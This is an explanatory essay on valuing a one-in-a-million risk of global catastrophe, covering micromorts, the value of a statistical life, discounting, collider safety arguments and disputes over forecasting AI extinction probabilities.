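# What a One-in-a-Million Risk to Everyone Costs, and Whether It Justifies Research on Global Catastrophes

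## The calculation step by step

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity, such as the impact of a very large asteroid, an engineered pandemic or, on some accounts, the loss of human control over an advanced AI system. Scholars disagree about how likely such events are, and many think some of them are extremely unlikely. One argument for studying them anyway comes from cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money. Multiplying the small chance that some cause kills a person by the number of people alive, and by the amount that governments think it worth spending to prevent one death, gives a large sum of money.

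Suppose that a cause gives every person a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it at some point in life, that there are 8 billion people, and that preventing one death is worth $10 million. Then:

0.000001 × $10 million = $10 per person

$10 × 8 billion people = $80 billion

Without the monetary values, the same multiplication gives 8,000 deaths. Later results that are not attributed to an author are calculated from these round inputs.

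For the United States alone, with about 330 million people, the risk amounts to 330 expected deaths, valued at $3.3 billion. An advocate who wants American officials to pay for work on AI risk can use this smaller figure without taking a view on what the United States owes to foreigners.

The $80 billion is an expected cost, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over everyone exposed. "Expected" here means the average over a great many repetitions of the same gamble, and that average may never occur as an actual outcome. If the cause is a single event that kills everybody or nobody, the death toll can't be the expected 8,000. Nobody dies in 999,999 cases out of a million, and 8 billion people die in the remaining case. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, draws the same distinction for physics experiments: the most likely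 number of deaths from a small risk is zero, but the statistical expectation can still be large.

A one-in-a-million chance of death is called a micromort. Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, recommended the unit for patients weighing small medical risks, and noted that people in his society faced about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles. A general anaesthetic carries about 10, not counting the risk of the operation itself, according to Spiegelhalter and Pearson's 2010 article in the mathematics magazine Plus. Running a marathon carries about seven, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. On British road statistics for 2024, one micromort corresponds to about 370 miles by car or 9 by motorcycle. Americans in 2010 faced an average of about 22 micromorts a day from all causes, so the base case adds roughly as much risk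 over a whole lifetime as an average American then faced in an hour.

The $10 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that prevent one death on average. It is not the price of a named person's life. If each of a million people would pay $10 to escape a one-in-a-million risk of death, the group would pay $10 million and avoid one death on average. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that the US federal government generally uses about this figure when it sets health and safety rules, though the economist Charles Jones, in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, ties it to an average American today.

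### From a lifetime to a year

A probability of death means little without the period it covers. A one-in-a-million risk spread evenly over an 80-year life is 1 in 80 million a year. (The yearly chances compound, but at this size the difference from simple division is negligible.) For 8 billion people, that means 100 expected deaths a year, at an annual cost of $1 billion.

Kent compares a risk of 2 in 100 million, slightly above the yearly base case, to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review of *Catastrophe* (2004) by the judge Richard Posner, reports estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year from asteroids, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts. The base case is therefore between a tenth and a hundredth of the asteroid risk reported in 2007.

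Eighty years of $1 billion add up to $80 billion only if a cost in the eightieth year counts as much as one today. Economists usually discount later costs. The present value of a stream is the amount that, invested now at the chosen rate, would just pay for all of it. For $1 billion a year over 80 years at a rate r, it is:

$1 billion × (1 − (1 + r)^−80) / r

| Discount rate | Present value of the base case |
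|---|---|
| 0% | $80 billion |
| 2% | about $40 billion |
| 3% | about $30 billion |
| 5% | about $20 billion |
| 7% | about $14 billion |

In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says that much of economics uses discount rates of 3 to 5 per cent, but he doubts that such rates suit human lives. At 5 per cent, he points out, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. The effect is smaller over 80 years, but at 7 per cent a death in the last year still counts for less than a two-hundredth of a death now, and at 2 per cent for about a fifth. The table also holds the VSL at $10 million throughout. If people grow richer and pay more for safety, the VSL will rise and offset part of the discount.

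The $1 billion annual figure is the right one to compare with an annual research budget. Comparing one year's grant with the $80 billion present value overstates the case eightyfold. The present value is suited to a single decision with lasting effects, such as whether to build something that would permanently lower the risk.

Both the $1 billion figure and the table are based on a risk spread evenly over time, but not every danger is spread that way. If all of the risk fell within ten years, the cost would be $8 billion a year for those ten years and nothing afterwards. Not everyone alive today has 80 years left, so the steady $1 billion a year describes a population that stays at 8 billion as births replace deaths. The cost in later years therefore includes the risk to people who do not yet exist.

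The estimated cost of a risk shouldn't depend on whether the risk is stated per year or per lifetime, but under one of Posner's proposals it does. He suggested dividing the value of a life by 100 whenever the probability of death is smaller than one in a million. A lifetime risk of exactly one in a million is not below that threshold, so the cost in the base case stays at $80 billion. The same risk stated as 1 in 80 million a year is below it, so the cost over 80 years falls to $800 million before discounting.

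Parson rejects the proposal on other grounds. Posner had observed that studies of real choices do not cover risks this small. Parson replies that they hardly could, since the sums involved would be a few dollars or less, and that missing evidence gives no reason to choose a lower value. He adds that consistent models of how people trade money against risk give a constant value per life for all risks below about 1 in 1,000. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of attempts to stop particle colliders, objects more bluntly that the value of a life does not depend on how likely the person is to lose it. That goes too far as a general claim about willingness to pay, because wealth limits what a person can pay to avoid a large risk. For risks near one in a million, the claim is consistent with Parson's view.

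### Earlier versions of the sum

Kent was writing about the decision to start a new heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Around 2000, as the laboratory prepared to start it, physicists considered whether it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth's matter into more of its own kind. Theory gave strong reasons to think it would not. As a further check, two groups used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to set upper limits on the probability. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten-year run. Kent multiplied this by 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000.

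Kent stresses that these are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero. He objected to some physicists offering the limits alone as enough reassurance. He thought it clear that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a risk that might be equivalent to 120 deaths could not count as negligible. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, thought it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population.

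Kent's defence has two steps. First, everyone agrees that the size of a loss matters as well as its probability. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million dollars is worse than the same chance of losing one dollar. Second, societies are normally averse to risk, which makes a gamble at least as bad as losing the average amount for certain. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same reasoning for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. It treats a probability p of 6.5 billion deaths as at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths, whether one goes by expected value or adds some aversion to risk. This reasoning addresses much of the disagreement, but De Rujula's reaction suggests that some people do not accept trading a remote possibility against a certain death.

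For the Brookhaven collider, Posner used his reduced value of a life to put the loss of everyone at $600 trillion. He set the probability at 1 in 10 million a year, so the expected loss was $60 million a year. Over ten years of operation, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, the present value is about $500 million. He had initially estimated the collider's net benefit at $400 million, so including the risk turned it into a net loss of $100 million. Parson then substituted an upper limit from the CERN assessment, 1 in 500 million a year. This reduced the cost of the risk to $10 million, and the collider again had a net benefit. A more conventional value of life would push the result back toward a net loss. Parson concluded that numbers this malleable were unlikely to settle the question, although the attempt at least made people ask what the collider was worth to society.

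The calculation requires no special theory of catastrophe. Kent calls his observations elementary, and Parson connects Posner's method with a 1947 negligence ruling. To value the loss, *The Black Hole Case* multiplies $5 million by 6 billion people and gets $30 quadrillion. The base case's inputs give $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is the $80 billion.

That loss includes only people who are alive now. In what he calls a crude calculation, Kent estimates that extinction would also prevent about 10^17 future lives, some ten million times the present population, if humanity would otherwise last for the billion years that the Earth has left at roughly its present numbers. He concedes that it is hard to say who would be harmed by the absence of those lives. Future generations are left out of the base case to avoid that dispute, except for people who replace the dead within the 80 years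 of the yearly version.

### What the expected cost does not settle

The risk's expected cost of $80 billion is different from the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and from the value of a research project that may remove a little of it. The expected cost alone therefore does not imply that we should spend $80 billion on the risk.

For a small risk, the expected cost is nearly equal to the most it is worth paying to remove the risk, because the VSL is already based on what people would pay. A person who would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death has, by definition, a VSL of $10 million. The two amounts differ if many of the 8 billion people could not or would not pay $10, or if society is averse to losing everyone at once and would therefore pay more than the expected cost. Neither amount measures what the money can achieve.

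In a talk on his book, Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion: $7 million for each life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research against such an attack. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner argued that the real probability was surely higher, so the government was spending too little. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, Reason's report of the talk, objects that military, intelligence and general biotechnology spending protect against the same attack. Including that spending raises the implied probability to somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, by the reporter's guess, and weakens the case that the government was spending too little.

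Parson found a deeper fault in the division. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 ruling made an injurer liable for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss. The rule leads to the right level of spending when it compares one more dollar of precaution with the harm that dollar prevents, but Posner compared totals. Suppose that spending E lowers the probability P of a fixed loss L according to P = k × E^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how strongly spending reduces the risk. The best level of spending is then a × P × L, which equals the full expected loss P × L only when a is 1. If a is 0.1, so that doubling the budget lowers the probability by about 7 per cent, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss that remains. Parson also notes that if nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, however terrible it is.

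Research reduces risk less directly, since a telescope can't deflect an asteroid. In *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, Newberry counts equipment and staff as the cost of an asteroid search, and the expected value of learning the results as its benefit. Learning the results is useful when someone acts differently because of them. A NASA team similarly allowed for learning in 2003, when it recommended that future searches state their goals as the statistical risk "eliminated (or characterized)", as quoted in SpaceDaily's *NASA Releases Near-Earth Object Search Report*.

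With the share of the risk that a project removes as a separate factor, the full calculation is:

**value of research = probability × people × value per life × share of risk removed − cost**

A $20 million project that removes a thousandth of the lifetime risk in the base case prevents $80 million of harm before discounting, for a net gain of $60 million. If it removes only a ten-thousandth, it prevents $8 million of harm and loses $12 million, even though the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad in both cases. Each of the other factors can change the answer just as much. The probability is for an event with no track record, the value of $10 million per death comes from one rich country, and multiplying by 8 billion treats the death of everyone as 8 billion separate deaths.

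## How a probability this small is estimated

For an event that has never happened, the historical record can rule out large annual probabilities, but it can't establish one as small as the base case's 1 in 80 million. If a hazard has the same probability p every year, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so they would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving this long under a constant extinction risk above about 1 in 100,000 a year. This ceiling is 800 times the base case. Lowering it to 1 in 80 million would take a record of 240 million years.

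This upper limit applies only to hazards that were present throughout humanity's past, such as volcanic eruptions. Human survival in the Stone Age is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons or AI. Survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only look back on a past in which their species survived, however unlikely that was.

Smaller events of the same kind can sometimes make up for a short record. Asteroids are the best example, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the curve to impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics added, indicate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin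 agriculture worldwide. Kent cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for an asteroid 10 km across, close to the annual risk in the base case. He allows up to another factor of ten for doubt about whether such an impact would wipe out humanity. (The higher death toll in Parson's review presumably includes smaller impacts that would leave many survivors.)

Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones works because both come from the same physical process. Software failures are also common, but nobody has shown that their frequency can be used to estimate the probability of losing control over AI.

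### Limits from cosmic rays

Physicists had no minor strangelet accidents to extrapolate from, so they used evidence from natural collisions. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. If such collisions could produce a dangerous strangelet, one should have turned the Moon into strange matter long ago.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues quantified this argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the Brookhaven machine that Kent wrote about. They estimated that iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the lunar surface about 10^28 times. RHIC would collide gold nuclei about 2 × 10^11 times in ten years. But a strangelet made on the Moon would move fast and would usually break up before it came to rest, so they counted only one lunar collision in a million. That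 leaves 10^22 collisions without a disaster. Dividing RHIC's total by this number limits the probability of a disaster to 2 in 100 billion.

The result depends heavily on which natural collisions count as comparable. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays than iron nuclei, and collisions at RHIC's energy are rarer than collisions at the energy of earlier experiments. The last column below shows each limit multiplied by 6 billion, the number of people Kent uses.

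| Lunar collisions that count | Effective number | Limit over ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10^22 | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10^17 | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^11 | 1 | 6 billion |

Jaffe and colleagues took the limit of 2 in 100 billion very seriously because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies. But on the strictest reading, the Moon has had no more relevant collisions than RHIC would produce, so its survival sets no limit on the risk.

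Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered natural collisions that more closely resemble those at RHIC. The collider's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out nearly at rest and survive. Cosmic rays also occasionally meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in interstellar gas until the gas formed stars, and would then destroy the stars in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could cause at most half that number of explosions without contradicting what astronomers know, which gave a limit of 1 in 10^19 per collision. Over ten years of running RHIC, the limit becomes 2 in 100 million, which Kent used to calculate 120 expected deaths.

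This limit also would not cover a strangelet that lasted long enough to do damage at RHIC (about a ten-millionth of a second) but decayed in space long before a star formed. Jaffe and colleagues considered this case highly contrived, but they conceded that under worst-case assumptions no purely observational limit was fully satisfactory.

They argued from theory instead. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough, those lumps to carry a negative charge, and the collider to be capable of making one. Experts considered each condition unlikely. Even with generous assumptions, one model of how particles clump together gave a probability of about 2 × 10^-35 that RHIC would produce a representative dangerous strangelet in its lifetime. An estimate this small depends entirely on the model being roughly right.

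### Kent's criticism and his stricter limit

Kent objected to how both groups described their observational limits. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit was 2 in a billion a year, which adds up to 1 over that period, so it does not rule out a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error".

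In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at the source of the confusion. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon's chance of having survived would be about e^(−10,000), so its survival seems like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

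After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group removed the reassuring descriptions from its review and said it took no view on what limit would be acceptable. Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the group also accepted in the revised version that every observational limit could fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties. As far as he knew, the laboratory never sought new authorisation based on the revised version.

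Kent then asked what limit would match existing safety policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted efforts to reduce the risk from a nuclear waste site to continue until it fell below 1 in a million a year for the people most exposed. Accidents at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took this to mean that policy rejects any risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people, or 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. An event that killed all 6 billion people would have the same expected toll if its probability were about 8 × 10^-16, or roughly 10^-15, a year. Because societies are averse to large losses, he thought that the acceptable risk of killing everyone should be well below that. Counting the 10^17 future lives in his crude estimate would lower the figure to 10^-22.

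The base case's annual risk is more than ten million times Kent's figure of 10^-15, but his figure isn't a threshold for funding research. He was asking when people may create a new risk, whereas a funder facing an existing risk needs to know how much the research would reduce it. His figure also leaves out the experiment's benefits. He accepts that a full cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser limit, but adds that benefits can't make a risk negligible.

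Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test" instead. An artificial extinction risk would pass if it were smaller than the natural one, which is about 1 in a billion a year. Kent saw no reason why one unwelcome risk should justify adding another that people can easily avoid. He pointed out that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for saying that far more die of natural causes.

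### When the argument may be wrong

It is doubtful whether any single argument could show that a risk is below 10^-15, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger. *Probing the Improbable* makes this point with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is:

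**P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)**

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw in its argument, and that if there is a flaw, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. With the base case's other inputs, this raises the expected cost from $80 million to about $80 billion, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

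According to *Probing the Improbable*, a 1-in-1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed is, if anything, optimistic. It cites an analysis suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital studies suggest that 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong. These rates are only a rough guide to how often a safety argument fails, because they come from fields unlike particle physics and many mistakes leave a paper's conclusion intact.

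Calculations in physics have failed too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their theory was adequate but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using an incomplete theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth's interior. Calculations can also contain simple mistakes. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps, and if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. Kent's own paper misstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two until he corrected it in 2015.

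A related argument had a more serious flaw. Some physicists had worried that a collider might trigger a collapse of empty space into a lower energy state, which would destroy everything as it spread. About 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, without destroying us, so Jaffe and colleagues put the upper limit on the probability for RHIC at 2 × 10^-36. But if a collapse had already reached us, nobody would be alive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, and calculated a corrected limit of 10^-12 a year for accelerator disasters, which is still tiny but more than twenty orders of magnitude weaker.

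The hardest number to justify is the risk that remains if the argument fails. In the worked example it is 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a million, the total risk would be 2 in a billion, and if it were 1 in 10, the total would be 1 in 10,000. Jaffe and colleagues had in effect argued for a very low value. They wrote that the assumptions that invalidate the cosmic-ray limits do not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet, and that the theoretical reasons against one would still hold. Kent cautions that the theoretical and observational arguments are not independent, because the observational limits also rely on theory.

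Adding truly independent arguments reduces the problem. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) combined three. Several theories imply that the black holes would quickly decay. If they did not decay, they probably could not shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would have shown charged ones to be harmless. If they were stable and neutral, the survival of very dense stars would rule out the kind that could consume the Earth quickly. *Probing the Improbable* praises this structure but still considers it insufficient. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the combined argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. The paper found no adequate case for a figure that low.

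The published LHC analysis gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who worked on it, spoke of a probability below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. A figure that small holds only if the physics is right, and the chance that some part of it is wrong must be far greater.

*Probing the Improbable* argues that the formula does not forbid acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe, because where no plausible mechanism for a disaster exists, refraining is as likely to cause one as acting, and the two possibilities cancel. The paper also applies the formula to its own method. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

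The formula shows that an extremely small calculated probability can't be taken at face value, but not that the true probability is near one in a million, because that depends on a remaining risk that someone has to judge.

### Judgment and the wording of the question

One of the earliest published figures for a man-made global catastrophe is also close to one in a million. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent checked the wartime analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found no such probability, nor anything from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

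Repeating a number can also make people trust it more. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1 per cent annual chance of human extinction as a modelling assumption. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, describes how a Global Priorities Project report called the figure an estimate, and The Atlantic then told its readers that they were over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. Both later published corrections. Sandman adds that people overreact to many unlikely catastrophes but tend to treat "extremely unlikely" as "impossible".

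The format of a question can affect people's estimates more than the size of the risk does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate existential risks, sometimes as percentages and sometimes as odds of the form "1 in X". A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* described the gap between answers in the two formats as six orders of magnitude. An error that large would reduce the $80 billion in the base case to $80,000.

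A member of the institute's staff replied that the effect was probably weaker among specialists, who had already thought about the subject, and among "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The commenter agreed but pointed out that even a factor of 1,000 would make a massive difference. The staff member also acknowledged that there is very little research on how people forecast low probabilities.

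Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the differences much either. In a tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term indicators of long-term outcomes are hard to find.

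### The dispute over AI probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted model, or appealing to a good forecasting record. For AI, they say, no past event is similar enough and no model covers both technological progress and how people will govern it, so forecasters are left with personal judgment. In the institute's tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from superforecasters.

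Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecasting record helps with rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that he never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably showing that the first forecaster is better takes about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They conclude that systematic overestimates of rare risks can't be detected in practice.

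That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose every question concerns an event with a true probability of one in a million. A forecaster who answers 1 per cent to 300 such questions expects about three of the events to happen but will almost certainly see none, which would be good evidence that his estimates are too high. But exposing a forecaster who answers 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions, and nobody has that many settled questions that resemble human extinction. The objection therefore holds for estimates this small, which matter most for the base case.

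Another difficulty, raised by one of the essay's readers, is that AI risk has no clear baseline. For asteroids, it is clear what the risk would be if people did nothing about it, but companies already try to make their AI systems reliable in order to sell them. Estimating the benefit of safety research requires knowing the risk that would remain without it, and forecasters rarely specify how much other safety work they are assuming.

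*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts must think of a harm before they can assign it a probability. The paper proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. The proposal is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from, for example, a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium across Atlanta. Those insurers assume that the attack happens, so the programme is a better precedent for estimating a catastrophe's cost than its probability.

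Several replies accept that the probabilities are rough but argue that policy still needs them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The paper argues that doing nothing is also a choice, so whoever decides must work with imprecise and contested probabilities. Katja Grace points out on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that investors price the chance of a company's bankruptcy even though they can't watch that company fail hundreds of times to see how often it happens. A reader objected that traders lose money when they are wrong, whereas most AI researchers who estimate the probability of extinction have nothing at stake. Investors can also study the many other companies that have gone bankrupt, so they have more evidence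 than Grace's comparison suggests.

Deciding against a project can also imply an estimate of the probability. The benefit of the $20 million project that removes a thousandth of the risk equals its cost if the lifetime probability is 1 in 4 million. An official who accepts the other numbers but rejects the project as not worth the money is acting as if the probability were lower than that. He may be right, but he has no better evidence for his figure than the advocate has for one in a million. He could also reject the project for reasons unrelated to the probability, such as a better use for the money.

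Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Another reader asked how they could be confident of that if the probabilities are so uncertain, and whether policies should also have to make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that it is illegitimate for a state to limit people's freedom based on an estimate that reasonable people can reject. This argument is strongest against bans and licensing. A research grant does not restrict anyone's freedom in that way, although it still spends public money based on a guess.

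## How the value of a statistical life is estimated

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Probably none of them has that much money, and nobody knows whose death the payments would prevent.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out this approach in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, which asked what the people at risk would pay for a little more safety. He treated the rescue of a known person separately, because the public will often give far more for that. Analysts at the time usually valued a prevented death at the victim's expected earnings. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* notes that many people thought this too low, because we do not value our family and friends mainly for what they earn. Valuing lives by earnings would also give a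 retired person almost no value.

The name "value of a statistical life" still causes confusion. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worries that it sounds like a mugger's "Your money or your life!" and proposes stating values per micromort instead.

### The formula

Economists derive the VSL from expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers one outcome to another, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be a woman's chance of dying this year and w her wealth. Let U(w) be her utility if she lives with that wealth, and V(w) her utility if she dies and leaves it to her heirs. Then:

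Expected utility = (1 − p) × U(w) + p × V(w)

If a safety measure lowers p by a small amount Δp, her expected utility rises by Δp × (U(w) − V(w)). If she pays Δw for it, her expected utility falls by Δw times the expected marginal utility of money, which is the extra utility that one more dollar would bring her on average. The most she would pay is the amount at which the gain and the loss are equal. Dividing that payment by the reduction in risk gives:

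**VSL = (U(w) − V(w)) / ((1 − p) × U′(w) + p × V′(w))**

The numerator is how much better it is for her to live than to die. The denominator averages the value of an extra dollar if she lives, U′(w), and if she dies, V′(w), weighted by the probability of each. The result is in dollars and does not depend on the scale of the utilities, because doubling them all doubles both the numerator and the denominator.

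An example shows why the VSL can exceed everything a person owns. Suppose U(w) is the natural logarithm of w divided by $13,500, V(w) is zero, and the woman has $2 million in lifetime wealth. While p is small, her VSL is $2 million × ln(148), or about $10 million. She would pay about $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, which she can easily afford. With twice the wealth, her VSL would be about $23 million, because she would have more to live for and each dollar would matter less to her.

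The baseline risk, p, hardly affects her VSL. If money is worth nothing to her after her death, raising p from almost zero to 1 in 1,000 raises her VSL from $10 million to $10.01 million. This is why the value per life is constant for small risks, as Parson described.

The formula covers only what someone would pay for her own safety, as does the definition in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019). The EPA observes that many people would pay more for a measure that also protected others, as any measure against a global catastrophe would.

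### Wage studies

Nobody can observe utility, so economists look for choices that trade money against risk. The most widely cited studies use pay. If two jobs are alike except that one is more dangerous, employers should have to pay more to fill the dangerous one. Researchers estimate the difference with a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors. In a common version, each worker supplies one observation:

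ln(wage) = a + b × fatal risk + c × injury risk + d × other traits of worker and job + error

Researchers usually measure fatal risk in deaths per 100,000 workers a year. The coefficient b is roughly the proportional rise in pay associated with one more death per 100,000 workers, when the other listed factors are equal. If b is 0.002 and average earnings are $50,000 a year, workers receive an extra $100 a year for an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Multiplying $100 by 100,000 gives a VSL of $10 million.

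The estimate is sensitive to small errors because b is so small. An error of a tenth of a percentage point of pay changes the VSL in this example by $5 million. Dangerous jobs also tend to be noisy, dirty or likely to cause nonfatal injuries. If the regression omits those traits, it attributes the extra pay for them to the risk of death, and the VSL comes out too high. But workers with valuable skills can afford to choose safer jobs, so if the data omit those skills, the extra pay for danger looks smaller than it is and the VSL comes out too low.

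Better data have reduced these problems. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts every fatal injury at work and classifies it by industry and occupation, whereas earlier researchers often worked from samples. Some researchers follow the same workers from one job to another, so lasting differences between people can't explain the change in pay.

Workers may also misjudge the danger. Suppose they accept an extra $100 for what they believe is an added risk of 1 in 200,000, when the true figure is 1 in 100,000. Their choice implies a VSL of $20 million, but a researcher using the true figure calculates $10 million. But the Department of Transportation points out that workers who know a particular site and their own skills may judge the risk better than a researcher using averages for a whole industry.

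Publication bias also raises the average published VSL. A regression that finds lower pay in riskier jobs implies a negative VSL, which looks like a mistake, so the researcher may change the method or not publish the result. An estimate that is too high by the same amount raises less suspicion and is more likely to be published. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* draws on earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) that correct for this bias, and adopts a US value of $9.6 million.

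Purchases of safety equipment provide similar evidence, but it is often harder to interpret. The price of a bicycle helmet is only a lower bound on its value to the buyer, who may have chosen it partly for its looks. Car purchases are more informative, because buyers can choose among many combinations of price and safety.

### Surveys

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly what they would pay to lower their risk of death. In a typical survey, they tell respondents their current risk of dying from some cause, describe a product or public programme that would lower it by a stated amount, and ask whether they would pay a given price. They vary the price between respondents and use the share who agree at each price to estimate what the group would pay. In another design, respondents choose between options that differ in cost, risk and other features.

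Surveys let researchers study risks that have no market and know exactly what risk they described. But respondents don't actually pay, and many find small probabilities hard to grasp. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk should be willing to pay about $20 to avoid a two-in-a-million risk. In a 1999 article, James Hammitt and John Graham found that stated payments usually rose much less than in proportion to the risk reduction, and that some barely rose.

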